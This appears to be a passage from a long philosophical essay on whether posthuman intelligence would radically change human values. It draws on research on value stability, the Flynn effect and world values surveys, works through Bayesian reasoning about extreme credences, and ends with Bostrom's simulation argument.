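Some final values change greatly between childhood and adulthood. Most adults want sexual love, and many want children more than almost anything else. But sexual desire comes from the hormones of puberty, not from greater intelligence, and it develops in clever and slow children alike. A 10-year-old who can reason as well as an average 14-year-old doesn't start falling in love four years early.

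Experience and social roles change people too. An adult may have buried a friend, been poor, or held her own newborn baby. She has to earn a living, and other people rely on her. Some of this gives her knowledge, such as what grief is like, but much of it would affect her even if she learned nothing. A five-year-old with an encyclopaedic memory and a gift for logic would still depend on her parents to cook her dinner and set her bedtime.

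Researchers could separate these causes by comparing exceptionally able eight-year-olds with average 12-year-olds who do equally well on the same reasoning test. The able eight-year-olds should have values similar to the 12-year-olds' if intelligence shapes values, and similar to other eight-year-olds' if hormones, experience and roles do. The children in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth would have suited this comparison.

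Evolution has also shaped how children grow up over millions of years, because those who came to want partners and babies left more descendants. No similar process has shaped how human minds would respond to intelligence far beyond the present range. Posthumans might therefore change much less than children do, because no built-in programme would give them new desires, or much more, because nothing would keep the change within familiar limits.

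The analogy shows that people sometimes can't imagine what they will later love. It is much weaker evidence that greater intelligence would cause the change.

### How stable adult values are

Adults keep learning after puberty is over, so they offer a slightly better test of whether knowledge changes values. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a national sample of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years. Their value priorities were highly stable, meaning that people who cared more than others about a value at the start usually still did at the end. The main exception was women's attachment to security, conformity and tradition, which became less stable after about age 50. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* likewise reports that values were nearly as stable as personality over three years, although people gradually came to care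 less about self-interest and materialism.

Young adults' values change more. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016) followed people for eight years and compared each person's ranking of the ten values with their own earlier ranking. Between the first two surveys, the correlation was 0.45 or lower for a quarter of people. If the importance people give to values roughly follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 means that about 16 of the 45 pairs of values swapped places, just over the 15 that count as radical. Between the second and third surveys, the correlation was 0.61 or lower for a quarter of people, and a correlation of 0.61 means that about 13 pairs swapped places.

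Some of these reversals must be noise, because people who answer the same questions twice in a week don't give identical answers. If two rankings would correlate at only 0.8 when nothing had changed, an observed correlation of 0.45 would imply a true correlation of about 0.56, with about 14 pairs swapped. Even so, a sizeable minority of young adults seem to reorder their broad values a great deal within a few years, while they are finding jobs, partners and new friends. They don't become much more intelligent in that time, so ordinary life seems to be enough to produce large reorderings.

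Surveys suggest that most older adults' opinions change very little. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the same Americans answered three times, two years apart. They reasoned that if people change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If the first and second answers predict the third equally well, the differences probably come from temporary moods or careless answers.

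When 2,259 people were asked three times whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If none of them had really changed their minds, about 129 would have been expected to repeat the new answer the third time. The actual number was 147, so about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

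On most of the questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and the figure was never above 5%. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 40% of the questions. But if a different 1% of people changed their minds every two years, 25% would have done so after 50 years. The method also misses any change that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses data from six surveys that followed people for much longer, points to growing evidence that adults' attitudes change after major life events.

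A typical 60-year-old knows much more than she did at 30, so the stability of her values is mild evidence that gaining knowledge changes values little. It isn't evidence about the effect of greater intelligence, because nobody in these studies became much more intelligent.

### The end of history illusion

Research on how well people predict their own development gives them a reason to distrust the feeling that their values are settled. People often appeal to this feeling, as when a father says he can't imagine no longer loving his son and concludes that no amount of intelligence would make him stop.

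Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In their study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of the ten Schwartz values. Some then rated them again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the change people of each age predicted with the change people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories.

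At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller for older people but still present among those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the end of history illusion because people seem to think they have changed a lot but have more or less finished changing.

The older people may have misremembered how much they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, argued that the researchers should have asked people for predictions and then waited to see what happened. Quoidbach and colleagues did compare their results with a separate study that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between two sets of scores, the agreement was 0.52 for the measured change, 0.51 for the change people remembered and 0.65 for the change they predicted. So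 people seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change. But the two studies used different questionnaires, and the comparison covered only personality. Nobody checked whether people remembered their old values correctly.

Jarrett also pointed out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to care more or less about achievement in ten years. Her best single guess is that she will care about it as much as she does now, even though she is sure she will change. To address this, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed as a person and how much they would change, and found the same gap. They didn't repeat this check for values.

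A later dispute compared people's predictions with actual changes instead of remembered ones, but the changes were in life satisfaction, which isn't a value. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) found that Americans' satisfaction had changed more, in either direction, than they had predicted. Using the same data, *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) found that people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points on an 11-point scale, while the actual average was 0.97. But only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. The paper also found that younger people tended to expect too much improvement. The end of history illusion may therefore be fairly small and far from universal.

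Even a modest illusion weakens the father's argument. If people feel that their values are settled whether or not those values are about to change, the feeling is weak evidence that they will stay the same. His love for his son may well last, but the better evidence for that is how rarely parents stop loving their children, and even this evidence comes from parents of ordinary intelligence.

The illusion isn't evidence that people's values will change radically, either. People who underestimate how much they will change in ten years typically misjudge how much they will care about things like success or security. At 50, they usually still care about some of what they wanted at 40.

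### A century of rising test scores

The twentieth century offers a larger test, because scores on intelligence tests rose steeply. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that scores rose by 0.28 IQ points a year between 1909 and 2013, or about two standard deviations in total. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have had an IQ of about 70.

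Scores rose fastest on tests of reasoning about new problems, by 0.41 points a year, compared with 0.21 on tests of acquired knowledge. The gains have since slowed. Scores on tests of knowledge hardly rose after 1987, and scores in Norway and Sweden seem to have stopped rising.

The American psychologist Steven Pinker proposed in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that these gains also made people more moral, an idea he called a "moral Flynn effect". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

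1. During the twentieth century, people got better at thinking abstractly and about situations that aren't real.
2. This makes it easier to imagine being someone else, and harder to believe that one's own interests or group are special.
3. People who think this way are less willing to accept cruelty and discrimination.

Flynn illustrated the second step with a story about his father. He once asked his father how he would feel if he woke up one morning with black skin. His father thought the question was stupid, because nobody had ever woken up with a different skin colour. Since he wouldn't consider the question, he couldn't learn anything from it.

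In the sibling comparison by Edwards and colleagues, every 15 additional IQ points went with 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarianism. If the same rate applied over a century, a 30-point rise would make people 0.7 standard deviations less authoritarian, and the average person in 2013 would be less authoritarian than about 76% of people in 1909. That would greatly change a country's politics, although authoritarianism is only one part of what people value.

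It is doubtful that the rate applies, because scores can rise without a similar rise in intelligence. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains on the kinds of test they considered less closely related to general intelligence. People have also become more used to taking tests. If someone from 1909 did badly mainly because puzzles about abstract shapes were unfamiliar, a modern person's extra 30 points would be poor evidence of how much better they reason outside the test.

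The timing fits Pinker's proposal only loosely. Scores rose fastest between the two world wars, by about 0.72 points a year, while fascism was spreading through Europe. Tolerance in Western countries kept growing after the gains slowed. Pinker could reply that children who do well on tests in one decade don't run the country until several decades later. But the proposal is hard to test if the delay can be any length.

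### Values around the world since 1981

Comparing countries is more informative than comparing decades. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed 40 questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of what people think is important or acceptable. Between 1981 and 2022, 406,185 people in 76 countries answered these questions.

Countries became less alike on 27 of the 40 questions. The seven on which they moved furthest apart were whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether children should learn obedience. Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more tolerant on these questions, while average attitudes in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Countries have not simply been moving along the same road at different speeds, because some went in opposite directions:

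| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? | Australia | 39% yes | 18% yes |
| | Pakistan | 32% yes | 49% yes |
| Is responsibility an important quality in a child? | Canada | 53% yes | 47% yes |
| | Hong Kong | 19% yes | 52% yes |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (average, from 0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

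Values can change radically without converging, but divergence makes it less likely that intelligence or knowledge caused most of the change. According to Pietschnig and Voracek, gains in test scores were especially strong in Japan and Kenya and weaker in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. If rising intelligence were the main cause of tolerance, tolerance should have grown at least as much in Asia and Africa as in North America and Oceania. This comparison is rough, because a country can differ from its continent's average, and Japan's overall values are now fairly close to those of other rich countries.

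A better-known explanation is that people become more tolerant once they are rich and safe. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who no longer worry about hunger or war care less about obeying the group and more about expressing themselves. On this view, people may have wanted freedom all along but had to put survival first, so greater wealth and safety would change their choices without changing their final values.

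Wealth can't be the whole explanation either. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000, but the gap between their attitudes to homosexuality grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values, but found no clear link in Asia or Africa. It is also uncertain whether the wealth or the change in values came first. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* sets out the rival view that Western countries had to become less religious and less hostile to outsiders before they could grow rich.

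Institutions and local culture seem to matter a great deal. Over the 40 years, geographic proximity became a much better predictor of whether two countries had similar values, and countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values. Neighbours share television programmes, migrants, churches and political movements. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that rising wealth and power may even have led some non-Western countries to reaffirm their own traditions. These are mostly forms of social influence, which the radical-change hypothesis excludes.

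Much of the change within countries also comes from younger people with different views replacing older people who die. Kiley and Vaisey think this accounts for most change in American attitudes to gender, sexual morality and abortion. This replacement explains how a country's values can change greatly while hardly anyone changes their mind, but not why each generation grows up with different views. Knowledge may be part of the reason, since longer compulsory schooling seems to make people less religious. But a woman who has been tolerant since childhood hasn't gained a new value by learning more, even if her views are very different from her grandmother's.

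### Attitudes to homosexuality

Many people changed their minds about homosexuality during their lives. Kiley and Vaisey found signs of lasting change on all six of their questions about gay rights, which was unusual. By contrast, American support for legalising marijuana grew mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

The same change of opinion about homosexuality can come from different changes in a person's beliefs or values. One man opposed gay teachers because he thought they endangered children. He stopped objecting when he learned that they didn't, but he cares about children's safety as much as ever. A woman thought that a loving marriage was one of the best things in life. She got to know the two men next door, saw that they loved each other as she and her husband did, and came to want the same thing for them, so she now applies an old value to more people. Another man thought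 that sex between men was wrong in itself, even if it harmed nobody. If he no longer minds, he has lost a final value, or it has become much weaker.

The World Values Survey can't distinguish these people, because all of them would rate homosexuality as more justifiable than before. Researchers would need to ask them, before and after they changed their minds, whether homosexuality would be wrong if it harmed nobody and everyone involved was happy. The first man would say no both times, and so might the woman, but the second man would change his answer from yes to no.

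Some indirect evidence suggests that people's values changed, and not only their factual beliefs. In Western countries, people became more accepting of divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide as well as homosexuality, and many became less keen on obedience in children. One explanation for all these changes is that people came to give more weight to personal freedom and less to obedience and tradition. This is simpler than supposing that they had been making a separate factual mistake about each issue, which would be a strange coincidence.

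Such a shift could be radical for a very traditional person. Suppose a man ranks obedience, sexual purity and tradition third, fourth and fifth among his ten most important final values, and personal freedom eighth. If obedience, purity and tradition fall to the bottom and freedom rises to third, 17 of the 45 pairs of values switch order. But if someone had only obedience near the top, in third place, and it fell to tenth while freedom rose from eighth to third, just 11 pairs would switch. Most people probably changed less than in either example, since even in Canada the average rating of homosexuality rose by only a quarter of the scale in 20 years.

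It is harder to show that learning caused the shift. People did learn relevant things, such as when the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. But Kiley and Vaisey attribute the unusual speed of the change in the United States to intense public attention, political campaigning and shifts in what leading figures said. Psychiatric research was available in both Hong Kong and Canada, and people in both places became more accepting. Yet in 2020 the average person in Hong Kong was still less accepting than the average Canadian had been in 2000.

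## How much evidence an extreme credence needs

Learning and reasoning seem to change people's values somewhat, but researchers have found little sign that these changes replace most of what a person wants for its own sake. Someone could reasonably conclude from this that the radical-change hypothesis is unlikely, but they would need much stronger evidence to conclude that it is almost certainly false.

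A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is 30% likely. Credences below 1% or above 99% count here as extreme, though these cutoffs are only a convention.

### The case for a low credence

The best reason to doubt the hypothesis is that nobody has established how the change would happen. Puberty gives people new desires through hormones, and groups change their members' values through praise and disapproval. There is no comparable account of how learning or reasoning would remove most of a person's final values. In experiments, learning facts mostly corrected people's beliefs about how to achieve their goals. Moral arguments extended concerns that people already had, such as a dislike of causing pain, and careful thought brought particular choices into line with principles they already accepted. A person could go through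 all of this and keep her most general values. Even if Kant's argument succeeds, she gains one new commitment and can keep most of the others.

One popular argument for Hume's view doesn't help the doubter, though. The Oxford University Press blog post finds the view reasonable for superintelligent machines because they might come from programs for making paperclips, fighting wars or comforting lonely people, and it would be surprising if they all wanted the same things. That argument is about whether very different minds would agree, so it gives no reason to think that one human mind would stay the same.

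The measured effects are also modest. A degree seems to make people about 0.3 standard deviations less authoritarian, and 15 extra IQ points go with about 0.2 standard deviations more openness. Researchers have also used sibling comparisons, school-leaving laws and randomised experiments, which have different weaknesses. If knowledge and intelligence strongly tended to overturn people's values, researchers would probably have found signs of it with at least one of these methods.

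The hypothesis also requires that greater intelligence and knowledge, by themselves, change most of the important final values of most people.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four requirements can easily make a hypothesis look less likely than it is, because the requirements tend to hold together. If reasoning can change one final value, it can probably change others, and if it does so in one person, it probably does so in many. If each requirement had a 60% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be 13%. With 60% for the first and 80% for each later one, it would be 31%.

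These points make a good case that radical change is less likely than not. The obvious objection is that nobody studied had anything like a posthuman's intelligence or knowledge.

### What the absence of evidence is worth

Arguments from ignorance can be reasonable, though textbooks often treat them as fallacies. The lack of proof that ghosts don't exist is clearly a bad reason to believe in them, but it can be reasonable to think that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain the difference with probabilities. How strongly a negative result supports the drug's safety depends on the test's sensitivity, the chance that it reveals harm if the drug is harmful, and its selectivity, the chance that it shows no harm if the drug is safe.

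Suppose 300 out of 1,000 new drugs are toxic, and a company tests each one at the full dose. The test detects 90% of the toxic drugs and passes 90% of the safe ones. It will therefore pass 30 toxic drugs and 630 safe ones, so a drug that passes has only a 4.5% chance of being toxic.

Now suppose the company uses a tiny dose, at which toxic drugs rarely cause harm, and sensitivity falls to 10%. The test will pass 270 toxic drugs and 630 safe ones. A drug that passes has a 30% chance of being toxic, the same as before the test, and repeating the test a hundred times would not change that.

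An extra year at school or 15 more IQ points is a tiny increase in knowledge or intelligence compared with what posthumans would have. If values change steadily as intelligence and knowledge increase, even an increase this small might have a visible effect, so the modest effects found so far count against steady change. But studies of living people would also find modest effects if values began to change only well beyond the human range.

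It also matters how complete the available record is. If the timetable for the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle doesn't list Hatfield, a traveller can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. It is riskier to infer that two countries have no secret treaty because the newspapers haven't mentioned one. Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to judge arguments of this kind, and how convincing the students found them depended on the topic. There is no record of what minds far beyond the human range want.

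Supporters of the hypothesis can't use this gap either. The argument that radical change is likely because nobody has shown that enhanced people would keep their values has the same form as the one about ghosts.

### Updating in odds form

Bayesian updating is a way to revise credences in light of new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two rules that most Bayesians accept. A person's credences in a set of competing possibilities, one of which must be true, should add up to 1. When she learns something, she should lower her credence in the possibilities it rules out to 0 and scale up her credences in the rest by a common factor, so that they add up to 1 again.

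The calculation is often easiest with odds, which compare the credence that a claim is true with the credence that it is false. A credence of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 3/7. Evidence changes the odds by a simple multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance your neighbour is away, and then you notice her lights are off. If her lights are three times as likely to be off when she is away than when she is home, the new odds are 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, and your credence rises to 56%.

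For someone who starts with a credence of 30% in the radical-change hypothesis, becoming nearly certain works out as follows:

- **To reach 99%:** the odds must rise from 3/7 to 99, and 99 ÷ 3/7 = 231. The evidence must be 231 times more probable if the hypothesis is true.
- **To reach 1%:** the odds must fall from 3/7 to 1/99, and 3/7 ÷ 1/99 ≈ 42. The evidence must be about 42 times more probable if the hypothesis is false.

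A ratio of 231 is very demanding. If an observation would have a 92.4% chance of occurring if the hypothesis were true, it would need to have only a 0.4% chance if the hypothesis were false. It takes less evidence to reach 1% because 30% is already on that side of even odds. Other starting points need different amounts:

| Starting credence | Ratio in favour needed to reach 99% | Ratio against needed to reach 1% |
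|---|---|---|
| 10% | 891 | 11 |
| 30% | 231 | 42 |
| 50% | 99 | 99 |
| 70% | 42 | 231 |

### What small effects do to a credence of 30%

An example with invented numbers shows how far the studies of living people might shift a person's credence. The person starts out 30% confident that greater intelligence and more knowledge would radically change human values, with 15% on each of two versions of this hypothesis. On the gradual version, values change steadily with intelligence and knowledge, fast enough that researchers would probably notice large differences among living people. On the late version, radical change begins only beyond the human range.

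She then learns that researchers have found only small effects. She thinks this finding had a probability of 0.1 if the gradual version is true, and 0.9 if the late version is true or if there is no radical change. To update, she multiplies each starting credence by the probability of the finding, then divides each product by the sum of the three products, 0.78.

| Possibility | Starting credence | Probability of finding small effects | Product | New credence |
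|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual radical change | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 | 1.9% |
| Radical change only beyond the human range | 15% | 0.9 | 0.135 | 17.3% |
| No radical change | 70% | 0.9 | 0.630 | 80.8% |

Her credence in radical change falls from 30% to about 19%, and nine-tenths of that is in the late version, which nobody has tested. The finding almost rules out the gradual version, but it was equally likely whether the late version is true or there is no radical change, so it gives her no reason to favor either of those over the other.

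More evidence of the same kind would hardly change her credence. A second, independent finding of small effects would lower the total to 17.8%. Even if researchers ruled out the gradual version, the total would still be 15/85, or 17.6%. To go lower, she would need evidence or an argument against the late version in particular.

The figure of 0.1 may be too low. Small differences among living people could add up to a radical change over 20 standard deviations, though nobody can check whether the relationship continues that far. A woman who takes this seriously might put the probability of small effects at 0.5 if the gradual version is true. Her total would then fall only to 25%.

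### Choosing a starting point

No rule makes 30% the right starting point. One candidate is the principle of indifference, which is to give every possibility equal credence when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works well for an ordinary die, where each face gets one-sixth.

But the principle can give different credences for the same claim, depending on how people divide up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a square with sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Dividing the lengths into three equal ranges gives a credence of 1/3 that the sides are between 1 and 2 centimetres, which would make the area between 1 and 4 square centimetres. Dividing the possible areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, into 15 equal ranges instead gives a credence of 3/15, or 1/5, that the area is between 1 and 4.

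It gives even more varied answers about radical change:

| How someone divides the possibilities | Credence in radical change |
|---|---|
| Radical change, or not | 50% |
| No change, moderate change, or radical change | 33% |
| Gradual radical change, late radical change, or no radical change | 67% |
| How many of a person's top ten values drop out, from none to ten (six or more is radical) | 45% |
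| Every order in which she could rank the same ten values (15 or more reversed pairs is radical) | 92% |

The last figure is so high because ten values have 3,628,800 possible orders, and few of these are close to the original. That is not a reason to believe in radical change, because people don't order their values at random.

Objective Bayesians, who think that rationality requires more than consistency, look for symmetries that favour one way of dividing the possibilities. In the case of the square, one such approach treats the doubling from 1 to 2 centimetres like the doubling from 2 to 4, so it gives an answer of 1/2 for both lengths and areas. But it is much harder to tell which changes in a person's values are alike in the relevant way than to see that the faces of a die are alike.

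Subjective Bayesians allow any consistent set of starting credences. Some take comfort in theorems showing that, under certain conditions, people can expect their opinions to converge as they share more evidence. But the relevant evidence has to exist, and shared evidence can also make opinions diverge for a while. Suppose Ana and Ben both begin with a 30% credence in radical change. Ana puts 25 points on the gradual version and five on the late one, while Ben does the reverse. If both then learn about the small effects, using the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, Ana falls to 10% but Ben only to 27%, and further studies of living people would not make their credences converge again.

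Some Bayesians think that a person who knows very little may have a range of credences instead of a single number. If an urn contains ten balls and you have no idea how many are white, then on their view your credence in drawing a white one can be the whole range from 0 to 1. A range such as 10% to 27% might describe a careful person's opinion about radical change better than 19% does.

### Certainty and flawed arguments

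According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, Cromwell's rule is that we should never give anything a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone can show it to be false or true. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

The odds form shows why the rule makes sense. If someone's odds are 0, they stay 0 whatever they are multiplied by, so no discovery could change that person's mind. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* adds that nobody who starts with some doubt could become completely certain without infinitely strong evidence.

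Philosophers disagree about whether the rule has exceptions. Suppose a woman spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Her credence that the bias is *exactly* 0.5 is then zero, and she doesn't seem to be making a mistake. But the radical-change hypothesis covers a wide range of outcomes, not a single point, so this exception wouldn't justify giving it a credence of zero.

Cromwell's rule still allows a credence of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such tiny probabilities usually need more support than they get. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if her argument is sound. The probability that anyone should act on also includes the chance that it isn't:

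P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so you think there is only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, and only a one in a thousand chance of disaster even if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million. The possibility of disaster when the argument is sound adds almost nothing to this, so your credence should be about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate.

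Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff gave the wrong drug dose about 1% to 2% of the time, and another that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put an American collider's chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example from a later collider. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of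 a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance that such an estimate is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to arguments about human values. Suppose a philosopher develops Hume's view into an argument that radical change has a probability of only 0.1%. You think there is a 10% chance that her argument is flawed, in which case you would go back to 19%. Your credence should then be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 19%, which is about 2%. To get below 1%, you would have to be more than 95% sure that her argument was sound.

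A credence above 99% would be harder to justify. If an argument implied that radical change was 99.9% probable, but had a 10% chance of being flawed, your credence would be about 92%. You would have to be almost 99% sure that the argument was sound before your credence could exceed 99%. Such confidence is hard to justify in philosophy. Hume's and Kant's followers have disagreed for more than two centuries, and philosophers still disagree about whether there are moral facts.

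An argument that looks sound can also fail because of an unknown mechanism. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within. Kelvin could not reasonably have been sure that the Earth had no hidden source of heat, and it is similarly hard to be sure that no unknown mechanism could overturn people's values.

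The best remedy is several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only 1% of the time. If either one would justify a probability of 0.1%, your credence could fall to about 0.3%. But many arguments for stable values assume that the mind keeps its goals separate from its beliefs. Chalmers doubted that human minds work this way, and if he is right, those arguments may all fail for the same reason.

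### Who has the burden of proof

People often try to settle a question like this by deciding who has the burden of proof. A doubter might think radical change is an extraordinary idea, so she can treat it as false until someone proves it. A supporter might think the same about the idea that a mind a thousand times faster than ours would still want what we want.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports a 2007 objection by Hahn and Oaksford that writers on argument had been too quick to borrow the burden of proof from the courts, which must acquit unless the prosecution proves its case. A court needs a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt" because it has to make a decision. People who are only discussing whether something is true can raise or lower their credence a little without having to decide.

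*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the borrowing with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A man wants a friend to invest in his property, and a rival advises against it. If the friend remains in doubt, he won't invest, so the owner has to persuade him, while the rival can win without doing anything. That is a fair description of how the dispute will end, but the friend could decline to invest and still think the investment had a 40% chance of paying off.

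Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that when people want to find out the truth, the burden of proof generally falls on all of them equally. They point out that the presumption of innocence requires a court to treat the accused as innocent without taking a position on whether he is. Some guilty people will go free under this rule, which puts protecting the innocent first. Safety can justify an uneven burden in the same way. A handyman may refuse to climb a borrowed ladder until its owner shows that it is safe, even if he thinks it probably is.

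When truth is the aim, an uneven burden of proof can delay discoveries. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence for a bacterial cause in 1983, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't recommend antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think that doctors demanded too much evidence for the new theory, although they also mention the defence that the existing drugs were safe and worked well.

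They accept that people with new theories usually have more work to do, but say this is because others have already done the work for the old theory. A biologist who defends evolution can point to more than a century of evidence. Neither people who expect enhanced humans to keep their values nor people who expect those values to change have comparable evidence about enhanced humans.

The idea that supporters of a surprising claim should speak first is still partly right. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013), in *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, distinguish the duty to *have* enough evidence for a view from the duty to *provide* it in a discussion. The duty to provide evidence often falls more heavily on one side. In their example, someone who mentions that dinosaurs are extinct normally doesn't have to defend the remark, but someone who denies it does. A doubter can therefore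 fairly ask supporters of radical change to make their case before she replies. But if her credence in radical change is 0.1%, she needs evidence that justifies that credence, whoever speaks first.

This duty is greater the further a person's credence has to move. The woman whose credence is 19% after the finding of small effects would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 416 to reach 99%, or about 24 in the other direction to reach 1%. She couldn't become nearly certain of either answer without more evidence. With a starting credence of 2%, she would need a ratio of only about two to reach 1%, but she would have to explain why she had started so low.

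### "Not near 1", "low" and "near 0"

Critics of the radical-change hypothesis may have any of these conclusions in mind, and an argument for one may not support the others:

- **The credence should not be near 1.** To show this, a critic only has to find serious gaps in the case for radical change. For example, she might point out that Bostrom's valley and Forethought's random walk are analogies. This conclusion is compatible with a credence of 70%.
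- **The credence should be low.** This needs some reason to think that the hypothesis is false, or a good argument for starting well below 50%. The lack of a known mechanism, the modest effects and the size of the required change all help here.
- **The credence should be near 0.** This needs strong evidence against the late version as well as the gradual one, or an argument so reliable that the chance of a flaw in it hardly matters.

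When an argument for a claim fails, the claim is usually about as probable as it was before anyone offered the argument. So showing that an argument for radical change fails does not by itself justify concluding that our descendants will almost certainly want what we want.

The difference between "low" and "near 0" matters in practice. On a simple view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with a 19% credence in radical change should be willing to pay up to $19 for a bet that wins $100 if such change would occur. At 0.1%, she should pay at most ten cents. She should also be much less confident at 19% than at 0.1% in any argument that takes present human values for granted, as some versions of the simulation argument may do.

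## A test case: would posthumans lose interest in simulating their ancestors?

A forecast about posthuman values usually only has to be roughly right. If nearly all posthumans stopped caring about football, the few remaining fans would hardly matter. Bostrom's simulation argument leaves much less room for exceptions. One of its possible conclusions is that posthumans don't run simulations of their ancestors, and this could be false even if only one civilisation in 100,000 wanted to run them.

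### The three alternatives

An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of a civilisation's own past, detailed enough for the people in it to have conscious experiences. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied the workings of a human brain closely enough. He estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate all of human history using a millionth of its power for one second.

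Posthuman civilisations could therefore run a huge number of ancestor-simulations. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He adds that if you can't tell from your experience whether you live in a simulation, your credence that you do should equal the fraction of people like you who do. So if you know the third claim is true, you should be almost certain that you live in one.

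The claims come from a formula:

fsim = (fp × fI × NI) ÷ (fp × fI × NI + 1)

- **fsim** is the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- **fp** is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman.
- **fI** is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested, meaning that at least some members want to run ancestor-simulations and can afford to.
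- **NI** is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

The 1 stands for a civilisation's real history, and fp × fI × NI is the average number of simulated histories for each real one. Because NI is enormous, fsim will be close to 1 unless fp or fI is tiny.

Suppose a tenth of civilisations become posthuman, and each interested one runs simulations containing a million times as many people as lived in its own history before it became posthuman. The result then depends on how many are interested:

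| Posthuman civilisations that are interested | Simulated histories for each real one | People like us who live in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

So most people like us live outside simulations only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 posthuman civilisations are interested in simulating their ancestors. Even this limit is lenient, because Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run a million histories in one second. If each interested civilisation used one for a year, the limit would be about 1 in 3 trillion.

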